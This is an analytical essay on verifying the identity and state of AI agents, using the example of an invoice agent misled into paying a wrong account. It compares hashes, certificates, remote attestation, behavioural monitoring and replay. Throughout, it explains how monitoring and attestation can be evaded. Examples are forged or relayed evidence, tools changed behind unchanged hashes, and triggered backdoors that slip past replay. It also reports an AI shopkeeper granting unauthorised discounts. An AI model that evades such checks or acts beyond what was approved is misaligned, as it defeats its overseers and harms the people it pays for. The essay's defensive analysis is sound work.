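| 2. Payment tool added | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3. Supplier's note stored in memory | No | No | No |
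| 4. Older context replaced by a summary | No | No | No |
| 5. Sub-agent started | No, but the sub-agent needs its own certificate | No, but the sub-agent needs its own registration | No |
| 6. New model under the old name | No | No | Only if the proof covers the model's own computation |

The capability-bound certificate would have stopped the wrong payment, because the agent loses its access once it connects to the payment tool. The checksum would have stopped the agent earlier, at its first token request after the email tool's description changed. The day's invoices would have waited while somebody compared the old and new descriptions.

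But a matching configuration can only show that the agent has the powers somebody approved. An invoice agent's job is to get invoices paid, so the company might well have approved the payment tool at 09:12. The issuer would then have signed a new certificate, and every hash would have matched at 09:40. The agent would still have had the false bank details in its memory, and the money would still have gone to the wrong account.

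### What a matching hash can hide

The manifest includes a hash of each tool's code, but the agent's owner often can't see that code. With a closed-source tool, the hash covers only what the provider publishes, such as the name, the version and the format of the inputs. If the provider rewrites the tool without changing those details, the hash stays the same. This is very often the case with tools on outside servers, which are the tools an agent is most likely to add during a task.

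The capability-bound certificate relies on replay to cover this acknowledged gap, on the grounds that a change in behaviour will show up when the agent is rerun. That seems too hopeful for some cases. Replay runs the model again on the recorded input and compares the output. If the email tool began sending a copy of every message to a stranger, the model's output would not change, so replay would miss the change in the tool.

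General-purpose tools cause a different problem. Suppose the invoice agent had a tool for running commands on a computer. The manifest would list the tool correctly, but the agent could use it to download and run a payment program that the manifest doesn't list. The designers describe such a tool as declared but unbounded. They suggest running it in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can reach, or monitoring it while it runs. A sandbox makes the manifest a fair guide to what the agent can do, but it also makes the agent less useful.

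A signature proves who vouched for the list of permissions in a tool's manifest, but not that the tool keeps to it. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) uses four levels of assurance for a skill's manifest: unverified, declared, tested and formal. At the formal level, a program has produced a machine-checkable proof that the skill's behaviour stays within its declared capabilities. An issuer could consider the level before certifying a tool. The hash would be the same at all four levels, so the bank would have to be told the level separately.

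### Harmless edits

Correcting a spelling changes a hash as much as adding a payment tool does. Under Goswami's scheme, an agent has to register again whenever its prompt, tools or configuration change. If prompts and tools come from outside servers, the company would have to link registration to those servers. Some servers add tools after a login, so an agent under a strict match could lose its credentials by logging in.

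Supporters reply that most of the work can be automated. Goswami suggests making registration part of the automated software release process. The designers of the capability-bound certificate propose certificates that expire quickly and renew automatically, with entries that accept a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool. They calculate that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking under 100 microseconds.

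The arithmetic on computing time is right, but the larger burden is the time a person would need to review each of the 520 updates. Without that review, a malicious update receives a new certificate as promptly as a harmless one. A version range has the same weakness, since it allows updates by accepting more than one exact version of the code, and a rug pull could be released as version 2.3. Each reply makes the scheme more practical by giving up some of the protection that the hash was meant to provide.

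A more promising answer is to renew automatically when the change is minor and send all other changes to a person. The company then needs a rule for what counts as minor, which the hash can't supply.

### Two agents with one hash

On a literal reading of the second view, two invoice agents with equal hashes are one agent, even if only one of them paid the wrong account.

Goswami's authorisation server refuses to register two agents with the same checksum. This mainly defends against an attacker who copies an agent's prompt and tools to impersonate it, but it would also stop a company from registering two identical agents separately. Goswami also gives each agent its own key, so that one can't use a token issued to another. The capability-bound certificate includes a public key, so two copies with different keys would have different certificates. Both are good engineering solutions, but they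 use the key rather than the hash to tell copies apart.

Comparing a single agent's hash at two times can also miss changes made in between. Suppose the invoice agent adds the payment tool at 09:10, makes a payment and removes the tool at 09:35. At 09:40 its hash is the same as it was at 09:00, so somebody who compared only those two values would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed. Comparing the hash at every request would have caught the change, provided that the tool calls passed through the check.

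If a new configuration means a new agent, it is also hard to say what has changed. The same agent continued with the invoices after its configuration changed at 09:10. Goswami keeps numbered versions of each registration, which assumes that something carries over from one version to the next. Most supporters could accept a weaker claim, that the agent persists through the change but loses its permission to act until someone approves the new configuration. That claim fits the mechanisms better and keeps the benefit to the bank. It also means that an issued identifier names the agent.

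### Who computes the hash

In the capability-bound scheme, the agent recomputes its own manifest hash at run time. The new hash will reflect the payment tool if the program reports it correctly, but an attacker who controls the program could keep sending the hash from 09:00, and the bank would see a match.

A proxy can refuse a call to a tool that isn't on the certified list, whatever the agent reports about itself. But it can only refuse calls that pass through it, so someone has to make sure the agent has no other route to the tools. Goswami's library sends a checksum of its own code, which the server compares with the official release's. But the library computes that checksum itself, so an altered copy could send the official value. Goswami therefore offers an optional stronger version in which the evidence comes from a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor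 that can prove which code was loaded into it.

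## Third view: the same attested running state

On the third view, the agent at 09:40 is the same agent the bank approved only if its machine can prove at 09:40 that it is still running what the bank approved. A certificate issued at 09:00 doesn't prove this, and neither does a hash the agent's program computed of itself.

The case for being this strict is that names, certificates and approvals all describe the past. An attacker who breaks into the invoice agent's machine at 09:20 can use its certificate too. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel*, an IETF draft (Mihalcea, 2026), points out that a compromised computer can present a valid certificate and keep the trust of everyone it deals with. If the bank had fresh proof of what is running now, before it acted on the request, it wouldn't have to rely on the company's change log or hope that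 somebody had noticed the break-in and revoked the certificate.

### Who measures, who checks and who decides

Remote attestation is meant to supply this proof. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the IETF as RFC 9334) divides the work among three roles. The attester is the machine that runs the agent. It produces evidence, which consists of signed claims about its hardware, software and settings. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, the values an approved machine should produce. The relying party, here the bank, uses the verifier's result to decide what to do. The hardware maker also has to vouch that its chips measure and sign correctly.

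For the invoice agent, a check would go roughly like this:

1. The bank sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The agent's machine puts the nonce together with its measurements and signs them with a key that ordinary software can't read.
3. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
4. The bank reads the result and accepts or refuses the payment.

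The nonce stops an attacker from replaying yesterday's evidence, which would contain yesterday's nonce. It proves that the machine signed after the bank asked, but the signature can cover a measurement taken before the request, such as one from 09:00.

The evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the "background check" model, the bank passes it on when it receives the request. In the "passport" model, the agent obtains a result from the verifier in advance and shows it to the services it uses. Mihalcea considers the background check essential where freshness matters most, and the passport better for speed or when the bank can't reach the verifier. The background check clearly suits the third view better, although it lets the verifier see that this company is dealing with this bank, and when.

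### Adding changes to a register

A program can't give convincing evidence about itself, so something that started earlier has to measure it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system. That program measures the core of the operating system before starting it, and the core could then measure an application. On the invoice agent's machine, the application would be the program that runs the loop, and that program could measure the agent's prompt and tools.

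A security chip can keep the results in a register. Software can't write a value of its choice into the register. It can only add a measurement, by this rule:

new register = H(old register || measurement)

H is a hash function, and || means joining two values end to end. Real registers hold very long numbers, but the method works the same way with small ones. In this example, H gives the remainder after division by 97, which would be useless for security because anyone could find two inputs with the same remainder. The register holds 20 at 09:00, the email tool's new description has the measurement 31, and the payment tool has the measurement 45.

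| Change | Old register and measurement, joined | New register |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New description of the email tool | 2031 | 91 |
| 2. Payment tool added | 9145 | 27 |

A verifier that receives only the number 27 can do little with it. It can't work backwards from a real hash to the changes that produced it. The same two changes in the opposite order would have given 55, and after a few dozen changes there would be far too many acceptable values to list in advance.

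The machine therefore also sends an event log, which lists the changes in order. The verifier starts from 20, applies 31 and then 45, and gets 27, which is the value the chip signed. If somebody had deleted the payment tool from the log, the result would have been 91 and the verifier would have rejected the log. Once the log matches the signed value, the verifier can look up each entry. It might find a reference value for the new description but none for the payment tool, and report that to the bank.

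The register also shows that the agent added a payment tool at 09:10 and removed it at 09:35, which a comparison of two configuration hashes would miss. Removing the tool adds another entry, so the register doesn't go back to 20. But two agents with identical tools can have different registers if they gained the tools in a different order. Comparing registers is therefore a poor test of whether two agents are alike, and the verifier has to read the log.

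All of this depends on the changes reaching the register. Birkholz and colleagues note that a chip of this kind collects nothing by itself and needs another component to feed it values. For a new tool, that component would normally be the agent's own program. Attestation can show that the program was an approved version when it started, and an approved version would presumably record every tool. But an attacker who later takes over the running program through a bug can add a tool without recording it.

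### What protected hardware proves

A trusted execution environment helps when the company rents the machine, because it protects the agent's program even from the machine's owner.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the general guarantee as a certificate that a stated program, run on a stated input, produced a stated output. The paper notes that a program that fetches a weather report can prove which website the report came from, but not that it is raining. Similarly, the invoice agent might prove that the new bank details arrived in a message from a particular mail server, but not that the account belongs to the supplier.

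The guarantee also depends on the hardware. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) warn that these environments require trust in the manufacturer and remain vulnerable to attacks that extract their keys. Someone with an extracted key could sign evidence for a program that never ran.

Genuine evidence can also come from the wrong machine. Suppose an attacker runs an altered invoice agent on an ordinary computer. When the bank sends its nonce, the attacker forwards it to an unaltered agent in a protected environment and passes the answer back. The signature, nonce and measurements are all correct, but the measurements describe the protected environment rather than the attacker's computer, which is the machine the bank is talking to.

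The remedy is to include in the signed evidence a value unique to one connection, such as one that both ends derive from its secret keys. The bank compares this with the value for its own connection, and borrowed evidence doesn't match. Mihalcea treats this binding as paramount and cites a 2026 vulnerability made possible by its absence. *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026) proposes extensions that would carry attestation inside TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. One or both ends of the connection could use them.

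### Evidence before a payment

Attesting an agent only when a connection opens is not enough, because its model, tools and policies can change while the connection stays open. *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication*, a short draft by Jiang and Wang (November 2025), discusses this problem.

Jiang and Wang therefore require that the other party be able to obtain fresh evidence, bound to that connection, about both the machine and the agent-level state that matters for the decision before a high-impact operation goes ahead. The agent should also be able to supply this evidence without setting up the connection again. They leave the design of a mechanism for this to others.

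Their draft expired in May 2026, but the IETF's SEAT working group, which deals with attestation over secure connections, has taken up the idea. Its July document repeats both requirements in substance and gives starting a payment as an example of a high-impact action. The evidence should cover whatever affects the agent's behaviour, such as its enabled capabilities, policy settings and current permissions.

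Under these rules, the bank would ask for evidence at 09:40, when the payment request arrived. The posture assessment that Kasselman and colleagues propose could use the same kind of evidence, but it takes place when an issuer grants or renews a credential. For the invoice agent that was 09:30, so the bank would have to rely on information that was ten minutes old. With fresh evidence, the bank would learn about the payment tool before the money moved, if the agent's program had measured the tool.

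### Configuration, conversation or actions

"Running state" could mean many things, and designers have chosen very different parts of it to check.

*The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) starts from the agent's configuration. The agent produces a zero-knowledge proof on its own machine, for example that its configuration hash matches the one it enrolled with. Every proof must contain a new nonce, and Damodaran recommends rejecting proofs more than 300 seconds old.

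Damodaran acknowledges that the protocol doesn't detect changes in behaviour after an agent summarises its context or receives an injected instruction. More surprisingly, it doesn't detect new model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) after enrolment, even though one of its aims is to prove that an agent runs an authorised model. This may be because Damodaran leaves the exact proof to each deployment. Hashing the weights afresh each time should reveal a replacement, but if the machine reuses the hash from enrolment, the proof stays valid even when the weights change. The draft expired in October 2026.

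*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds the conversation to what can be checked. It divides an agent into a static identity, which includes its model and tools, and a dynamic state, which includes its context, its workload and whether its tools currently work. Signed credentials cover the static identity. To check the dynamic state, the other party gives the agent a small task, such as summarising a text, looking up the date and computing a hash, and times the answer. The other party can also check the agent's context by comparing records of the conversation. Both convert their records to the same format and hash them, the agent signs its hash, and the other party compares the two hashes.

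The context check is a sensible way to find out whether an agent has lost its place after a restart, but it is weaker as a defence. Xu and colleagues argue that a dishonest agent could pass only by forging a signature or finding two contexts with the same hash. However, an agent under an attacker's control has its own signing key and a copy of the conversation. Its program could pass without doing either, by signing a hash of the honest copy while sending the model something different. Preventing this would require something outside the agent's program to observe what the model receives.

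*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that measures an agent's actions from outside its program. AEGIS is for computing clusters that many researchers share, where an attacker may take control of an agent with valid credentials. Each agent gets a profile of the files, network addresses, tools and amounts of data that its task requires. A monitor in the operating system records which files the agent opens, how much it reads and writes, where it connects and which programs it starts. Every second the monitor signs this evidence, and a central verifier compares it with the profile. The verifier can have an agent slowed down, cut off from shared files, suspended or stopped.

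On one large server, AEGIS detected all four of the designers' attacks in each of three trials. In a separate simulation, it raised no alarms over 42 legitimate actions, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. It detected one of the four simulated attacks only by using a list of known injection patterns. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that an action counts as a violation only if the profile forbids it. A profile for the invoice agent could block connections to an unapproved payment service, but a payment to the wrong account through an approved service would look much like any other payment.

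### Between the check and the payment

Even good evidence shows only what state the agent was in at an earlier moment. The invoice agent could prove its state at 09:39:58, gain a tool a second later and send the payment at 09:40. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Mihalcea judges that more frequent attestation can shorten the gap but that the gap "cannot be entirely eliminated". Ideally, evidence would show that any later change must follow a policy the bank accepts, but Mihalcea knows of no current system that guarantees this.

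The size of the gap matters. Damodaran's 300-second window would leave time for several of the changes in the invoice example. AEGIS, with a bundle every second, took about half a second to detect an attack, because its designers started each attack midway through a one-second period. By then the agents had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, which is very little of a large scientific dataset but could be enough for a payment order.

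A program could narrow the gap by blocking changes to its prompt and tools between producing the evidence and sending the payment. The bank would then need to check only that the agent runs a version of the program with this rule. This looks workable for the parts of the configuration that the program controls, but it would not stop the owner of a tool server from changing the code behind a tool, or a provider from changing a model.

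### Text without a reference value

Reference values work well for a program file, because many machines should hold exactly the same one. Nobody can publish the correct hash of the invoice agent's memory at 09:40, because that memory depends on which suppliers wrote that morning and what the agent noted down. Even if the machine measures the memory perfectly, the verifier will have nothing to compare the measurement with.

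The check that Xu and colleagues propose avoids this problem by using the other party's own copy of the conversation. That works between two agents that have been talking to each other, but the bank has no copy of the agent's correspondence with suppliers, and the company probably wouldn't want it to have one. Once the conversation has been summarized, an honest agent fails the check if it hashes the shortened context. If it hashes the stored full conversation instead, the check doesn't verify what the model now reads.

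Measuring the text can still be useful later as a record, although it doesn't help the bank decide at 09:40. If the register contains a hash of the supplier's note, the company can't replace the note undetected after the wrong payment, and an investigator can confirm which version the agent stored.

If the attested state includes the context, then under the third view the agent never stays the same for more than one step. If it leaves out the context and the memory, what remains is mostly the configuration, and the third view becomes the second view with much better evidence. Like the second view, it also needs keys to tell identical copies apart. Attestation is probably best understood as a way to find out whether an agent still meets a standard that someone else has to set.

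### When the model runs on someone else's machines

The hosted model is a more practical obstacle. The company could put the invoice agent's loop in a protected environment and prove that it sent the right prompt to the provider's address. But M1 runs on the provider's machines, which that evidence doesn't cover.

Grigor and colleagues note that protected hardware can now run large models, so an organisation that hosts its own model can attest the whole agent. If the model runs behind another company's service, that company would have to change its systems to produce the evidence, which Grigor and colleagues consider typically infeasible for large services.

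They propose verifiable execution traces instead. Their main concern is that the host, whoever operates the machine running the agent's loop, could dishonestly alter the prompts, substitute another model or invent the agent's answers. The agent's owner publishes an Agent Identity Document, which lists the model and each tool and specifies how to check each one. The agent's identifier is the hash of this document. As the agent works, it collects a proof for every call to the model or a tool. Anyone can then check that each proof is valid and that the calls fit together into one run of the agent described.

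For the hosted model, the proof comes from a notary, a separate service that joins the secure connection between the agent and the provider. The cryptography prevents either the agent or the notary from completing the connection alone, and of the two, only the agent can read the messages. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the exchange. The agent can later reveal parts of the exchange, such as the model's answer, while hiding its password for the provider. The provider doesn't have to change anything.

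For less sensitive calls, Grigor and colleagues suggest sending the messages through a proxy in a protected environment, which is faster but handles the text unencrypted. Their trading agent used the proxy for public market prices and the notary for calls to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. An authenticated trading decision took 5.8 seconds with this setup and 4.2 seconds when the proxy also handled the model calls.

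This defends against a dishonest host and works with today's services, but it doesn't solve the problem of the sixth change. The proof shows that an answer came from the provider's server, and Grigor and colleagues assume that the server behaves as its interface specifies. If the provider puts a new model behind the name M1, every proof will still be valid. Their scheme also doesn't guarantee freshness, so a host could present an old proof or withhold an answer it doesn't like. They suggest adding timestamps or public random values. Without such an addition, a trace is better suited to checking an agent's past work than to proving what is running now.

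### What the checks cost

The published measurements cover different tasks on different machines, so they give an idea of scale and not a ranking.

| Design | Setup | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Damodaran: proof about a configuration | Prototype, figures given as illustrative | About 187 milliseconds to produce, under 5 to verify |
| Xu and colleagues: credentials, test task and context check | 24-core server, public test blockchain, 1 to 50 pairs of agents at once | About 13.5 seconds in total |
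| Li and colleagues: monitoring of actions | One 256-core server, evidence every second | About 0.04% of processor time for the verifier |
| Grigor and colleagues: proxy | Small cloud machine, one short message to Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.97 seconds, against 1.80 for a direct call |
| Grigor and colleagues: notary | As above, with up to 32 messages | 2.46 seconds for the first message, 6.61 for the 32nd |

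Waiting for the blockchain and for the model to do the test task takes up most of the 13.5 seconds. Hashing is fast, and Xu and colleagues hashed a context of about 40 megabytes in milliseconds. In AEGIS, the monitor adds more overhead than the verifier. The monitor made reading 28% slower in a stress test that only read files, but its overhead stayed at about 4% in simulations of mixed work with up to 500 agents.

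Grigor and colleagues say that a call through the notary typically takes less than three times as long as a direct call. That is fair for short exchanges, but by the 32nd message four of the five models they tested had passed that limit, and the fastest model took almost eight times as long as it did when called directly. The agent sends its whole conversation again with each message, so the notary has more to process each time. It is therefore slowest on long tasks, where an agent has the most opportunity to change. Summarising the conversation would reduce the delay, as they suggest, but would also be another change to the agent's context.

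A few extra seconds hardly matter for a supplier payment, but they would for an agent that makes hundreds of small calls. That is a good reason to ask for evidence only before important actions.

### Auditing code that stays secret

If the maker of the payment tool keeps its code secret, attestation can confirm that the tool has not changed since yesterday, but not whether it was already malicious.

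One reply is to run the audit inside the protected environment. The maker and the bank agree on an audit program whose code both can read. The maker then loads the audit program and the secret payment tool into the environment. The hardware signs a statement that this audit gave this result for code with this hash. Allen and colleagues describe hardware that can hide a program's input while certifying its output, and here the input is the tool's secret code. When the tool later runs in its own protected environment, the bank can compare the tool's hash with the one in the signed statement.

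This answers the objection that secrecy makes attestation empty, but only to the extent that the audit is reliable. An audit that checked one of the formal proofs Metere describes would give strong evidence about the tool's permissions, while a simple search for suspicious instructions would give much weaker evidence. The tool might also download new instructions after passing, so either the audit would have to rule that out or the later evidence would have to include the download. The maker also has to make sure that the audit result doesn't reveal the code it wanted to hide.

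As well as reading the code, an auditor could run the whole agent on a set of invoices, some with false bank details, and certify how often it paid the wrong account. The bank would then have evidence of how the agent acts, and could ask for the same test again after a change.

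## Fourth view: the same behaviour

On this view, an agent stays the same as long as it acts as it did when somebody approved it, even if its parts have changed. The company could give the invoice agent a newer model, reword its prompt and move it to another machine, and the agent might still pay the right suppliers the right amounts. Nothing important would then have changed for the bank.

An agent's behaviour can also change while its identity checks still pass. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a research agent that passes its review and is deployed. Six weeks later it sends more of its queries to outside search services, states doubtful points with certainty and leaves out conflicting evidence. Nobody has attacked it or changed its model. Its accumulated context and memory have changed how it acts, but its credentials remain valid, and a hash that leaves out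 memory would still match. Identifiers, hashes and attestations are all indirect evidence of what an agent will do, so it is reasonable to want to examine its behaviour.

### Making access depend on conduct

The article proposes "behavioral attestation", under which an agent keeps its access only while its behaviour stays within approved bounds. The operator records which tools the agent chooses in which circumstances, how it reaches decisions and how confident it sounds, then compares recent work with a baseline from the time of approval. A small shift leads to closer monitoring, a larger one to reduced access and a severe one to suspension. The article's real example is Anthropic's Project Vend, in which an AI system ran a shop. Over time it gave more unauthorised discounts and accepted less plausible claims of authority, but kept full access. The article gives no measurements of this drift.

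*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) makes the idea more concrete with a "behavioural fingerprint" measured over a chosen period. In its example, the 30-day fingerprint consists of a response time of 220 milliseconds, a refusal rate of 3% and an average trade of $5,000. If the agent's documentation promises responses in under 200 milliseconds, the mismatch is flagged. But a busy server would cause the same mismatch, and an attacker could redirect a single trade without noticeably changing any of the three numbers.

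Behavioural monitoring is also hard to apply to the invoice agent, which works for only forty minutes, too short for a useful fingerprint. The agent had no payment tool at 09:00, so its first payment, at 09:40, departs from the baseline whether it goes to the right account or the wrong one. Monitoring of this kind seems better suited to agents that repeat similar work thousands of times. AEGIS, Li and colleagues' monitoring system, needs no baseline because it compares actions with what the job allows, but this tests whether an agent acts acceptably rather than whether it acts as it did before.

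How much of an agent's behaviour can be compared also depends on who is observing it. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) separates black-box evaluation, which relies on what an agent says, from white-box evaluation, which can also examine the tools it called. The company could do a white-box evaluation, but the bank sees little more than payment requests.

*AI Identity* (2026) rejects behaviour altogether as an identity signal, because the same prompt can lead to materially different actions. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls the randomness of a model's output), in some cases every repetition produced a different text. This rules out exact repetition as a test, but many runs could still reveal a change in the agent, just as enough throws show whether a die is loaded. Getting enough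 runs is difficult. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) reasonably treats the gap between attesting an agent's environment and attesting its behaviour as an open problem.

### Agent Identity Evals

Perrier and Bennett turn the view into a definition. Take an agent's attributes, such as its role, goals and tone, and choose a period, a tolerance ε and a way of measuring the distance d between two versions of an attribute. The agent's identity is the set of attributes a for which

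d(a at time t, a at time t′) ≤ ε

for every two times t and t′ in the period. Because every pair of times must match, an attribute can't creep away in small steps. But somebody has to choose the period and the tolerance. The invoice agent's role may pass for forty minutes and fail over a year.

They propose five measures:

| Measure | Test |
|---|---|
| Identifiability | Start the agent several times and count how often it describes itself as expected |
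| Continuity | Ask about information from earlier in the session |
| Consistency | Ask the same question in different words and compare the answers |
| Persistence | Compare the agent's accounts of its identity and goals across sessions |
| Recovery | Mislead the agent, correct it and measure how far it returns |

The recovery score, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is

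R = 1 − d(corrected, original) / d(misled, original),

with negative results counted as 0. If a misleading instruction moves the agent's answer 0.40 away from the original and a correction brings it back to 0.10, R is 1 − 0.10/0.40 = 0.75.

For persistence, the formula divides the distance between each session and the next by the largest distance between any two sessions, subtracts the result from 1 and averages:

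P = average of [1 − d(session t, session t+1) / largest distance].

Suppose the distance is 0.10 between the first and second of three sessions, 0.30 between the second and third, and 0.40 between the first and third. The two terms are 0.75 and 0.25, so P is 0.5. If all three distances were ten times smaller, P would still be about 0.5, even though the agent had hardly changed. With only two sessions, as in Perrier and Bennett's persistence experiment, the one distance is also the largest, so P is about 0 if the accounts differ noticeably and 1 if they are identical.

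In their experiments, GPT-4o mini played the agent and also evaluated its answers, typically over 30 to 50 trials per condition. Every score in the main results table is 0 or 1. Identifiability scored 0 in all five experiments. Continuity and persistence each had three experiments with a score of 1, consistency had four and recovery had one. Perrier and Bennett interpret the zeros for identifiability as a persistent failure to state the agent's name and role, but they also suggest that a less strict test might help. The strict test seems the more likely explanation, since such a model can normally repeat a name from its prompt.

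The scores also did not reliably reflect the quality of the agents' work. In the persistence experiment, agents scored perfectly both with and without a memory of the previous session, but those with the memory made worse plans. In the recovery experiment, some agents planned well even though the score showed no recovery.

How an agent describes itself is weak evidence of how it behaves, and most of the five measures depend at least partly on self-description. The invoice agent could state its name, role and goals perfectly at 09:40 and still pay the wrong account. Perrier and Bennett outline a more useful experiment but report no results for it. They would disturb an agent midway through a task of 10 to 15 steps and see whether restoring its identity also restored its performance.

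### Drift in real coding sessions

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from 57 real sessions, mostly software work. The researchers copy the agent's context at various points, ask the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and then discard the copy so that the question can't affect the work. For comparison, they ask the same model the same question after meaningless filler of equal length. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it keeps to an AI assistant's usual reserved manner.

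Of 23 models tested on one session of 9,643 steps, 17 scored at least 0.30 points away from the filler condition. Across the wider set of sessions, the shift was already there at the first measurement and didn't grow afterwards. Summarising the context made little difference, with an average change of 0.03 points over 169 summaries. In a later extension, Anthropic's Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 hardly at all.

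These numbers need some caution because the average shift over all 57 sessions was only 0.165 points in the main judge's scores, and scores from judges in five model families differed even on its direction. A shift in manner also may not matter much to a bank. Real context from the same task made the agents' next tool calls more accurate, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the useful information in that context.

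A test of self-description would have missed the shift, because the model still gave almost entirely normal answers to questions about what it was, while its manner and stated preferences changed. If an agent's manner changes as soon as it has real work in its context, a baseline taken from a fresh agent will make ordinary working agents look as if they have drifted, so the baseline should come from an agent already at work.

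*Agent Drift* (2026) reports a more alarming result, with drift detectable after a median of 73 interactions. That figure comes from a simulation, so it depends on the simulation's assumptions.

### Rerunning the declared model

A verifier can also compare an agent with its declared model instead of with its own past. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, the paper that proposes the capability-bound certificate, describes a procedure called replay verification:

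1. The parties keep a record with hashes of the agent's input and output, the model version and the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. The sender signs the hash of the input, so the agent can't substitute another input later.
2. The verifier obtains the original input and checks it against the hash.
3. The verifier runs the declared model on that input with the same settings.
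4. The verifier compares the new output with the original. Depending on what the agent's certificate promises, the two must be identical or similar enough to reach a threshold. If the certificate promises nothing, the check is inconclusive.

The main measure of similarity, CharMatch, counts the positions at which both texts have the same character and divides that count by the length of the longer text. Suppose the invoice agent's 200-character output contains an eight-digit account number. If all eight digits are wrong and everything else is the same, 192 characters match and the score is 0.96. If an honest rerun adds one word near the start, every later character shifts position and the score can fall sharply. CharMatch can therefore penalise a harmless added word far more than a wrong account number.

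The verifier also needs access to the same version of the model, as Zhou acknowledges. If the provider put a new model behind the name M1 at 09:35, a verifier who asks for M1 at 10:00 will get the new one. The payment order from 09:40 may then pass, while honest work from 09:05 fails. The company could instead run some test inputs at 09:00, keep the outputs and repeat the tests later. This might reveal the replacement without the old model. Exact replay also depends on the provider's records. *DiFR* (2025), on which Zhou builds, requires the server to record enough about how it chose each piece of text for a verifier to repeat the choice.

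Even a perfect replay doesn't test whether the input is correct. If the false bank details were in the input, the original M1 might order the same wrong payment, and the check would pass.

### What fifty matching outputs prove

Zhou derives a limit on how often a secretly substituted model can differ from the declared one while passing every replay check.

Let p be the share of inputs on which their outputs fail to match. If the test inputs are independent, the substitute passes one check with probability 1 − p and all n checks with probability (1 − p)^n. Now choose a small probability α, such as 0.01. If p were large enough to push (1 − p)^n below α, passing every check would have been an extraordinary piece of luck. Ruling out that much luck leaves

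(1 − p)^n ≥ α, and therefore p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n).

The right-hand side is the bound, ε. For 50 checks and 99% confidence, 0.01^(1/50) is about 0.912, so ε is about 0.088, which means the substitute fails to match on at most about 8.8% of inputs (Zhou prints 8.9%). With 200 checks the bound falls to 2.3%, and 459 checks bring it below 1%.

The algebra is correct, but the result is weaker than it may sound, because 8.8% of 1,000 invoices is 88. The bound also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. A substitute might misbehave only when it sees one supplier's name, which appears on one invoice in 10,000. Fifty random tests have about a 0.5% chance of including that name. The substitute would be well within the bound, but an attacker who can send invoices could trigger the misbehaviour at will by using the name. The result also assumes that the model stays the same after the tests,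 so 50 passes at 09:00 prove nothing about a model swapped in at 09:35.

Zhou did test models with hidden triggers, known as backdoors, by training three kinds into three small open models. Replay detected them at least 90% of the time in each of 357 configurations, and about 99% of the time on average with only ten checks. But the altered models' outputs matched the originals' at an average of only 0.057, so they differed widely on ordinary inputs too. This is good evidence that replay detects crude backdoors, but it doesn't show how replay would perform against a model that differs only when the trigger is present. Zhou leaves stealthier substitutions as an open question.

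### How well models repeat themselves

Replay works only if an honest model gives similar output when rerun. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers at temperature 0, using 100 prompts of six kinds. None is among today's leading models.

| Model | Average CharMatch with itself |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
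| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

The study included 15,120 comparisons between outputs. Zhou reports 5,400 calls, but nine models, 100 prompts and ten repetitions would need 9,000.

Outputs from the same model matched at 0.538 on average, and outputs from different models at 0.114. The second average is above the 0.10 threshold that Zhou sets for prose, although Zhou states that it is well below. An output from the wrong model would therefore pass if it had an average score.

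Zhou's results also include CharMatch's best threshold for separating same-model from different-model outputs, 0.146. Even at that threshold, the share of honest outputs that fail plus the share of substitutes that pass is about 43%. If the two shares were equal, about a fifth of honest checks would fail, and an honest agent would have about six chances in a million of passing 50 in a row. These figures are based on an average over all nine models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 would do far better. Zhou proposes setting thresholds for each model and type of task, and flagging an output if any of four similarity measures is too low. This catches more substitutes than CharMatch alone, but it can also flag more honest outputs.

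Zhou suggests comparing meaning instead of characters in future. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, tried this with answers from Claude Sonnet 5. In one test, a dishonest operator submitted confident but false answers to the questions actually asked. With a fixed threshold and five reruns, 27 of 29 false answers passed. One put two Civil War battles in the wrong order, but it scored as close in meaning because it was about the same battles. More reruns didn't help, because they only made the estimate of the same small distance more precise. A threshold based on how much the reruns differed from one another caught 19 of the 29 false answers and rejected none of 15 honest ones, but 10 false answers still passed.

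For a payment, comparing the account number and amount exactly would be more sensible. This check could protect the money well but reveal little about which model did the work, because many different models would produce the same correct payment order. In Zhou's study, the gap between same-model and different-model outputs was smallest for JSON, a format for structured data.

### One unverifiable agent in a chain

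Checking each agent separately may not be enough when agents pass work to one another. Suppose the sub-agent reports that the supplier's account is genuine, and the invoice agent then pays. A replay can show that the invoice agent's declared model orders the payment when it receives that report. But if the sub-agent's model is too variable to replay, this method cannot show that the report came from the sub-agent's declared model. The same doubt then applies to the work of every later agent that relies on the payment.

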